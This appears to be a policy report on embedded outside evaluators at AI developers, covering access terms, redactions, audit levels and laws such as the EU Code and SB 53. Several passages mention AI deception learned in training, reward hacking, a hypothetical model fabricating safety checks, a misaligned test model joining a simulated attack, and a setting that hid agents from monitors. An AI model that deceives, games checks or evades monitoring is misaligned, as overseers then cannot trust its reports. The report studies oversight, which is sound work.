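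Each claim also requires different access. To check the first, evaluators need the training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards), or at least a random sample of them. Developers' own checks can miss problems. Anthropic reviews its environments for incentives to seek power, but Charnock and colleagues note that it missed some problematic ones before training and has not measured how well the review works. Checking the second claim requires models and computing power, the third requires records of what internal agents did, and the fourth requires the monitoring systems and the model's raw reasoning.

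Assessing specific claims gives both sides a clear scope. The developer knows what it has to show, and if it withholds something, the evaluator can name the claim it couldn't verify. It could also make sampling acceptable where a developer would refuse to hand over everything. Charnock and colleagues, citing Apollo, think that training data of this kind is commercially sensitive mainly in bulk. They suggest that early pilots could start with evaluators writing tests for the developer to run on its own checkpoints.

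However, an evaluator who checks a list of claims may overlook a danger missing from it. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to eventually investigate more widely. The first claim is also hard to establish from a sample, since a single badly designed environment outside the sample could have taught the model to deceive. Evaluators would need to report how much they examined as well as what they found.

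### Seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues divide the terms of an embedded assessment into seven questions. They published their answers on September 21, three days after the Forum's letter.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, agents' security controls and permissions, model alignment | At least all three |
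| How do they gather information? | Through infrastructure, staff and documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after particular events, or unannounced | Ongoing work, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
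| What terms govern it? | Access rights, information security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What becomes public? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where do serious concerns go? | No formal route, a senior safety employee, an oversight body, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body, and in time the government |

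Alignment here means whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The paper focuses on risks from a developer's own use of AI, but only the first question is specific to that subject.

Under the paper's access rule, the developer grants any request for additional information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it tells the evaluator. Evaluators often don't know in advance which records matter, so requiring them to justify every request would favor the developer. The paper largely agrees with the Forum about publication. The developer reads the report first and has a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether any redaction is material to its conclusions. The developer then publishes a plan for the recommendations it accepts and reports on its progress.

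Developers have reason to worry about such access. An evaluator who works in the building may overhear conversations about unrelated projects or learn how engineers approach a problem, and redaction can't remove that knowledge from memory. Charnock and colleagues propose company-managed devices, activity logs, checks on what leaves the premises, separate work areas and limits on later jobs with competitors. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who can move straight to a rival.

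Experience in other industries shows that such arrangements can let outsiders examine sensitive systems securely. Inspectors from the European Central Bank use lockable offices inside the banks they examine and have read-only access to relevant systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit agreed points within nuclear facilities, and officials of the inspected country may accompany them. But banks and nuclear operators face inspection under laws and treaties, so these examples are much weaker evidence about whether a company that can refuse inspection will accept the same terms.

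Some measures that protect a developer's secrets make it harder for evaluators to learn uncomfortable facts. Charnock and colleagues observe that in informal conversation, employees may tell evaluators about concerns they haven't raised with management. They are less likely to do so with a company escort in the room. A developer could escort evaluators only near its most sensitive equipment and let them speak privately with staff, so that evaluators miss less than they would under constant supervision.

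Companies also fear that evaluators will create evidence against them. A federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators notify the developer of legal demands for their records and seek confidential treatment where possible. They also accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because an assessment that could never reveal wrongdoing would offer no assurance. But while participation is voluntary, companies that accept scrutiny take on risks that their less open competitors avoid.

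The paper suggests that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings come out. A company might accept an evaluator more readily on those terms, but it could then end the evaluation on learning that the report would be critical. This concession would undo much of the rest, because it would restore the veto that editorial control is meant to remove. An exit clause would be easier to defend if it let the developer end future access without stopping a report on work already done.

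### The autumn agreements

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced its four on November 16. The evaluators have different tasks and see different things:

| Agreement | What the evaluator studies | What it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
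| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their developer, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
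| OpenAI and Goodfire | Problems that arise during training runs | The inner workings of models, analyzed with Goodfire's own platform |

METR has considerable freedom within narrow limits in its work on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts at a task. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, but only for the selected run and within the agreed access. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

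Transluce is studying OpenAI's internal tests. Any developer's internal tests can miss serious problems. Charnock and colleagues cite the Anthropic model "Hacker-Opus" as an example. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, although the same checkpoint showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to an independent check on the company.

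The pilots are also shorter than Charnock and colleagues recommend. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, while Transluce has six weeks from early December. Amodei pledged an ongoing arrangement. Both OpenAI pilots may be long enough to answer a defined question, but a model's training and the tools around it keep changing, so a finding from January may no longer hold in June.

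The publication terms differ more sharply, even between evaluators at the same company. For three of the agreements the evaluators or the developer have described them in some detail:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | A point of contact; the announced terms don't mention interviews |
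| Public reporting | Anthropic can't veto publication | Two reports covering methods, conclusions and limitations | A report under Transluce's editorial control, with no results on internal-only models |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
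| Transparency about terms | METR may describe redactions and say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

### Redactions and evidence

Anthropic's categories include customer data, legally privileged communications and details of its models' architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), which is based on the company's announcement. Customer data and architecture fit the interests in the Forum's letter, which does not mention legal privilege. Privilege protects a company's ability to get frank legal advice, but it could also keep an important account of an accident out of a report if lawyers had directed the internal inquiry. METR may call a redaction unjustified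 as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Those categories did not apply to METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, published three weeks after the announcement. METR explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove material that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

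The table gives readers a rough idea of what they are missing, which a strict confidentiality clause would have prevented. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide. Even when the terms are disclosed, then, readers can know that evidence exists and that it mattered but still be unable to check the conclusion. The October categories should leave more evidence in METR's future reports if Anthropic interprets them narrowly, but a broad reading of "architecture" could remove much of the same material.

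Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to a statement by Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. This protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, because embarrassing details are often also confidential. If Apollo found that training rewarded deception and wanted to quote the task that did so, OpenAI could not ask it to drop the finding because it was embarrassing, but could ask it to remove the task as confidential.

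If a company redacts part of a report, Apollo Research can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo considers this an essential part of the pilot. Its reports will also list the questions it was unable to assess. A company that redacts heavily would therefore have to accept a public statement that evidence was missing, which gives it some reason to limit its redactions. Transluce has a similar right, but under its arrangement OpenAI has broader grounds for requesting redactions, which cover any non-public information.

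### What employees say

Apollo can't publish what it learns from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own proof, such as system logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

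This rule has some justification, because an employee may misremember, speak imprecisely or know only part of what happened, and a report that repeats the remark as fact could mislead the public. The rule also encourages evaluators to look for records. But employees' accounts are most valuable where no record exists, for example when a manager told staff informally to ignore a warning. The company whose conduct is in question would then control whether the public heard about it. In its letter, the Forum asks for candid conversations with staff and includes no such requirement. An evaluator could instead publish the account as unconfirmed, together with the company's reply.

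Under a further restriction reported by NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That employee might have the most to report and the strongest reason to avoid attention. Anthropic says its staff may speak to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment. This is closer to the Forum's condition, although how freely staff talk will also depend on whether they trust Anthropic not to penalize them.

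### Findings on models the public never sees

The agreement between Transluce and OpenAI restricts publication most for the models outsiders know least about. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but it may publish results only from released ones. It will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

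If Transluce found that an internal-only model fabricated safety checks, the committee would learn about it but the public would not. The committee could press the company to fix the problem, and Transluce's access to the committee partly meets the Forum's demand for direct communication with the board. But reporting to directors can't replace public reporting, because outside researchers couldn't examine the evidence and other developers wouldn't learn to look for the same fault. The announced wording also leaves unclear whether an unreleased checkpoint of a released model counts as internal-only. If it does, much of the evidence about how a behavior developed during training could be kept from the public.

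OpenAI's interest in keeping its plans from competitors could justify removing technical details, and perhaps delaying publication until the model is public. A complete ban on publication goes further, because it would also block a general statement that internal models had deceived their users. Such a ban is hard to reconcile with the main reason for embedding evaluators, that some of the most serious risks arise from models the company has not yet released.

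### Approval of evaluators, appeals and deadlines

Each staff member Transluce sends needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such vetting is normal where inspectors see sensitive information. Countries can reject individual nuclear inspectors, for example. But vetting threatens independence if a company uses it to exclude its sharpest critics. The stated grounds for screening offer some protection against that, and Transluce could presumably tell the public if it thought OpenAI had misused them.

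OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access during the pilot. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve a concern, Transluce can also raise it with the committee directly. METR can publicly criticize Anthropic's redactions, which puts pressure on the company but doesn't restore the missing text. Neither arrangement gives the final decision to anyone outside the developer and the evaluator.

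The length of any delay before publication is another weak point. Constantin reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems first, but Transluce's announcement gives no number of days for the company's advance review of the report. Even a complete, independently written report can arrive too late to influence a decision about releasing or training a model.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

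Some researchers thought OpenAI's program fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She said none could read the company's internal Slack messages, which would show what employees were telling one another. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, compared the arrangement to hiring auditors for a specific job. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

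Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is stronger evidence than either complaint, since Transluce accepted the terms and has an interest in the program's success. Apollo calls its work a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and describes its access as scoped. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI tied the program to its commitments under the White House accord and left out Altman's pledge. The accord calls only for independent external auditors or evaluators, which is much easier to provide than what Altman pledged.

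In reply, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models OpenAI's researchers use.

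Ahmad's description may be accurate and still not answer the critics, because an evaluator can have deep access to a few systems that the company selected and no way to discover a problem elsewhere. Developers also restrict what their own employees see, so "employee-like" can't reasonably mean access to everything. The Forum and Charnock and colleagues compare the evaluator to an employee who assesses the same risks, which is a more workable standard. Such an employee can follow an unexpected lead by asking a colleague or reading a discussion. The approved list and the lack of Slack access make that much harder for Apollo's team.

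The lack of an agreed standard is a better reason to start with pilots than with terms this restrictive. By November, OpenAI could consult the Forum's letter, Apollo's principles and the GovAI paper, and Anthropic had already announced broader access for METR. OpenAI therefore had more open terms to choose from, although none of these was an industry standard and the details of Anthropic's arrangement come mainly from Anthropic.

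More access would not be enough by itself. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A small team could learn less from six weeks of reading internal messages than from well-designed experiments on a few models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access, but they have not settled the details.

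## The case for access and reporting set by law or professional standards

A developer that grants access by agreement can narrow it in the next agreement or offer none. OpenAI, for example, will decide how much access to offer Transluce in 2027. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, xAI said it had commissioned no independent test for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model its answer covered.

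Financial audits don't depend on a company's goodwill. An American company that sells shares to the public must have an independent firm audit its annual accounts, and if it hides its books, the auditor can't give it a clean opinion. Some people want similar rules for AI developers, covering what evaluators see, how independent they are and what they report. Such rules would also apply to companies that don't volunteer for any scrutiny and so avoid the costs and risks that more open competitors accept.

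### An audit system for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system could work. The paper's 48 authors, who don't all endorse every claim, include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to be hired under such a system. The paper defines an auditor's role as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and measuring its systems and practices against outside standards. Both tasks require deep access to non-public information.

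The audit would cover the whole company, including its internal use of models and its security. It would assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, poor information security, and harm from people's relationship with AI, such as emotional dependence.

Audits differ in how much they take on trust, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor sees and relies on | Status in January 2026 |
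|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mainly about one system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, with more direct checks across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
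| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If a developer says it has stopped a model from making up safety checks, an auditor at AAL-1 might test the corrected model and accept the company's account of the retraining. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare that account with training records and staff interviews, and ask whether the company would catch the same fault in another model. At AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that the company had falsified the records or supplied a model other than the one it uses. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

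Depending on the level, auditors might examine a model's internals and training, the company's use of computing power and the records of its safety decisions. A few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. For example, an audit of a model's safeguards might expire when the company replaced them. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

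Private organizations would do most of the auditing. The paper argues that governments struggle to recruit enough experts and keep up with new models, and that a government that both regulated and audited AI would hold too much power. Governments would instead set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones. The paper also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards.

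### What "appropriate" access means in Europe

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code promise to give evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. Access counts as appropriate if the developer follows best practice, matches the state of the art, or uses more innovative methods. This wording lets standards rise as methods improve, but it doesn't specify whether evaluators should be able to inspect a model's internals.

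Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to make the term concrete. They separate access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed, then combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Meaning of "appropriate" | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
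| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access gives evaluators the whole system, including the activations (the numbers a model computes as it works), and lets them retrain it. The information evaluators receive can include training data, safeguards and the developer's own test results.

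Deeper access reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question once in a thousand attempts. A black-box tester who asks 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, whereas a tester with access to log-probabilities can read its likelihood directly. But log-probabilities can also help a competitor work out a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can control such risks, for example by letting evaluators run specified analyses of the model's internals without giving them the weights.

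The match between these levels and the Code is the paper's own interpretation. The paper treats black-box access with little information as "best practice", so a developer could cite it to defend a fairly shallow test. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is also open to interpretation because it calls for "sufficient" technical access. The Code is more specific about time and gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

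### How long and how deep access has been

Few tests have lasted that long. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the durations that developers and evaluators have published, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its work. The table gives the document behind each figure:

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time | Original document |
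|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI's system card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly within one week | METR's report |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | OpenAI's system card; METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report |
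| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before launch | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |

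The two figures for o3 would agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, 20 working days before the launch on August 7, but it had to deliver preliminary results by August 1. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro says only that outside groups had "a number of weeks". Many developers publish no duration, so these cases may not be typical.

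Short access can leave an evaluator with nothing to report. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected that designing suitable experiments would take significant time, and gave no formal assessment. UK AISI had three days and its American counterpart had a week, both far shorter than the period the Code treats as normal. The Code allows for exceptions, so these short periods don't prove that Anthropic broke it.

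In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that the longest continuous access it gave testers was more than two weeks, and that their usage was capped, though at higher limits than the public's. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported more than three weeks and no caps. But it also wrote that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with evaluators it would not name, so its answers may describe a plan rather than access already given.

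The deepest option OpenAI ticked was access to a helpful-only model without filters. It did not tick either of the two options that go deeper, a way to retrain the model without safety checks or direct access to its activations or weights. Under the January taxonomy, even a helpful-only model with a visible chain of thought counts as black-box access. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators across the industry also had only black-box access, and many had no more access than an ordinary customer. The 2026 agreements with embedded evaluators go further, but only for a few organizations.

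### What the law requires

No law or commitment in this table gives every outside evaluator a right to test an unreleased model:

| Instrument | Status | Outside evaluation | Protection for outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers must evaluate the riskiest models, but may do so themselves | Covers people who report breaches of the Act |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories promise outside evaluation, with exceptions | No retaliation for testing or publishing, under conditions |
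| California's SB 53 | Binding | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | None specific to them; covers some of the developer's employees |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Similar disclosure, with no required audit | None specific to them |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Government may get early access | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Signatories promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator | None |

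The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate and attack their own models and document the results. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower rules to reports of breaches. Those rules cover people who work for a company's contractors, so they could protect an evaluator's employee who tells the authorities that a developer broke the law. They offer much less protection to someone who wants to publish a worrying result about a developer that has broken no law.

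The Code is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. A signatory that relies on either exception tells the Commission which one.

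The Code's strongest terms apply after release. Signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, including access to the chain of thought where available. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

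This is close to the legal and technical safe harbor that researchers requested in 2024, and it sets a deadline, which OpenAI's supplier terms do not. But it would do little for the evaluator who found invented safety checks in the March 10 checkpoint, because that checkpoint never reached the market.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for their frontier models and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, though they could lawfully report that none were.

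SB 53 still makes a developer's promises harder to withdraw. The developer must follow its own framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a danger. That protection doesn't cover an outside evaluator's staff, because they don't work for the developer.

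New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. According to Brundage and colleagues, both state laws cover information security fully, and misuse and unintended behavior in part. Neither covers the fourth kind of risk in their proposal, which includes emotional dependence on AI.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It tells federal agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework would let a developer give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so an evaluator can't use it to demand access.

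The White House accord of September 29 makes broader promises with even less legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported. The accord has four layers, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
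2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord adds that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. In December the companies set deadlines, and Stan reports that each will have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. A company may therefore hire its auditor before it has written the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The companies set no date for finishing an audit, and none of the four layers requires them to publish the auditor's findings.

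### Testing by government institutes

The American and British institutes also depend on voluntary agreements, yet some of their access has been deep. OpenAI says it gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards for the institute's 2025 work on them, along with helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse and the chain of thought of the models that monitor users. The company also switched off some protections and its account-banning system so that testers could study one part at a time.

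The two sides met about once a week. The institute would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and testing would begin again. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and triggered many warnings that would probably have led to a ban. This is good evidence that a willing developer can offer more than a law would probably require. But the institute relied on OpenAI's willingness, and it had only days with some other models.

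The institutes can publish results, and in late 2024 they released joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But OpenAI's account of the 2025 work doesn't mention any right for either institute to publish without the company's consent, and OpenAI itself disclosed most of the flaws to the public. Executive Order 14409 lets the public see even less. It makes government access subject to "nondisclosure requirements", and the National Security Agency (NSA) will measure models against a classified benchmark. Agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

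The NSA's director helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the standards, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centers would add a second technical opinion, but that opinion could be kept secret, like the benchmark.

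A law could secure an institute's access without making the institute independent of the government. If the White House office that receives the American center's informal reports favored fast releases, it could press the center to soften a finding, just as a developer might press a private evaluator. Either kind of pressure would be less likely to succeed if there were both public and private testers with separate rights to publish.

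### Slow rules, scarce auditors and secret reports

A statute can take years to pass, while a new kind of model may need new tests within months. A law that required a particular test could force evaluators to keep running it after models had learned to recognize it. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by fixing the terms of access and leaving the methods to auditors. A minimum testing period, a ban on retaliation and a limit on delaying publication don't depend on how models work. The depth of access is harder to fix in advance. The Code's word "appropriate" will still apply as models change, but a developer can also use it to justify giving little access.

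The shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious problem. METR has six employees working at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI, while the accord alone commits six companies to hiring auditors. If the law suddenly required audits, developers could turn to large consulting firms with little experience testing AI. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors by specialty and letting several organizations combine their skills in one audit. They would also start with AAL-1 and ask only the leading developers for AAL-2. This seems sensible, though training people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity will take longer than accrediting them. Until enough people are trained, the Code's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator may exempt them from the tests that matter most.

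Required audits can also turn into box-ticking, as they sometimes have in finance. An auditor might confirm that a company has a monitoring policy, that someone signed it and that staff completed the training, without finding out whether the monitor works. In METR's test at Anthropic, changing one setting hid agents' activity from the monitoring system, a flaw that such a checklist would miss. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to borrow from penetration testing, in which hired attackers look for unexpected ways into a system and combine small weaknesses. They would let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when something looked wrong. Permitting auditors to investigate this way doesn't guarantee that they will, so the body that oversees them would need to inspect the quality of their work as well as their paperwork.

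A legal right to inspect a company also leaves the public uninformed if the report stays secret. Under SB 53, large developers send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but the public doesn't see them. The accord's auditors likewise report to the company's board. A regulator or director can act on details that would be dangerous to publish, but the public can't tell whether they have.

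Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. Readers of a company's accounts similarly see the auditor's opinion but not the working papers behind it. The comparison works only if the auditor writes the public version. The paper lets "auditors and companies" publish it, so a developer could summarize criticism of itself, as it already does in its system card. A law could instead require publication of the auditor's own conclusion, the level of assurance behind it and a list of what the developer withheld.

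## Whether disclosure deadlines and embargoes fit findings about AI models

A law or contract that limits publication delays has to set a number of days and specify when the count begins. Software security has several such limits, from the linux-distros list's 14 days to Project Zero's 90. Security groups designed them for mistakes in code, which a vendor can usually correct and a finder can demonstrate without the vendor's help. With findings about unreleased AI models, the developer often can't correct the problem, and the tester often can't demonstrate it without the developer's help.

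### How a model differs from a program

| Feature | Flaw in released software | Finding about an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A patch usually removes the flaw | New training or filters may only make the behavior rarer |
| Reaching users | Each user has to install the patch | The developer can update a hosted model for everyone, but can't recall downloaded copies |
| Repeating the test | Anyone with a copy can do it | The evaluator needs the developer's consent |
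| Proof | One working demonstration is often enough | Often a rate, with a margin of error |
| Discovery by others | Increasingly likely within weeks | Only people with access can find it before launch |
| Others affected | Products that contain the same code | Rival models with the same weakness, and products built on the model |
| Harm from publishing too much | Attackers can use the flaw | Attackers can use the method, and developers can train on the test |

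Retraining might make a model invent safety checks less often, or teach it to do so only in situations the test doesn't cover. An evaluator that had to wait for a complete fix might never publish. The disclosure deadline should therefore be counted from the day the evaluator reports the finding, and the evaluator should publish how much less often the behavior now occurs. Developers of hosted models don't need the extra weeks that Project Zero used to allow for installing patches, because their users have nothing to install.

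A threat to publish puts pressure on a software vendor because the finder has a copy of the program and can keep testing it. A pre-release evaluator may lose access when the test ends, and also hopes to be invited to test the next model. In its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that evaluators could publish without approval if they tested the released model independently, but that results from pre-release testing stayed confidential or needed approval. An evaluator on those terms can warn OpenAI that it will repeat the test after launch, but the warning puts little pressure on the company if the behavior appeared only in a pre-release checkpoint.

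Findings about AI models are also harder to prove. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, its score could plausibly fall between 74% and 89%. A developer can reasonably ask whether a deception rate from a small test would be similar in a larger one. Answering that takes time, but usually much less than retraining a model.

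Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their disclosure deadlines because different people now find the same software flaws within a short time. That reason for haste is weak before a model launches, since outsiders can't examine the checkpoint, but becomes strong on launch day, when anyone with an account can start attacking the model.

A weakness may also affect companies that the evaluator has never dealt with. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini, a former penetration tester, said that penetration testers have rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when. When he found flaws in AI, he wrote a paper and posted it online. He didn't know whom to warn when a flaw in a developer's model also affected every company that had built a product on it.

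### What evaluators should withhold

Ten members, among them the United States, Britain, Canada and the European Union, cooperate on test methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still listed what evaluators should share as unresolved. The Canadian institute offered an answer that summer. It wants evaluators to publish as much as they can, including the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold:

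- test questions and answers that contain dangerous information, for example about making weapons
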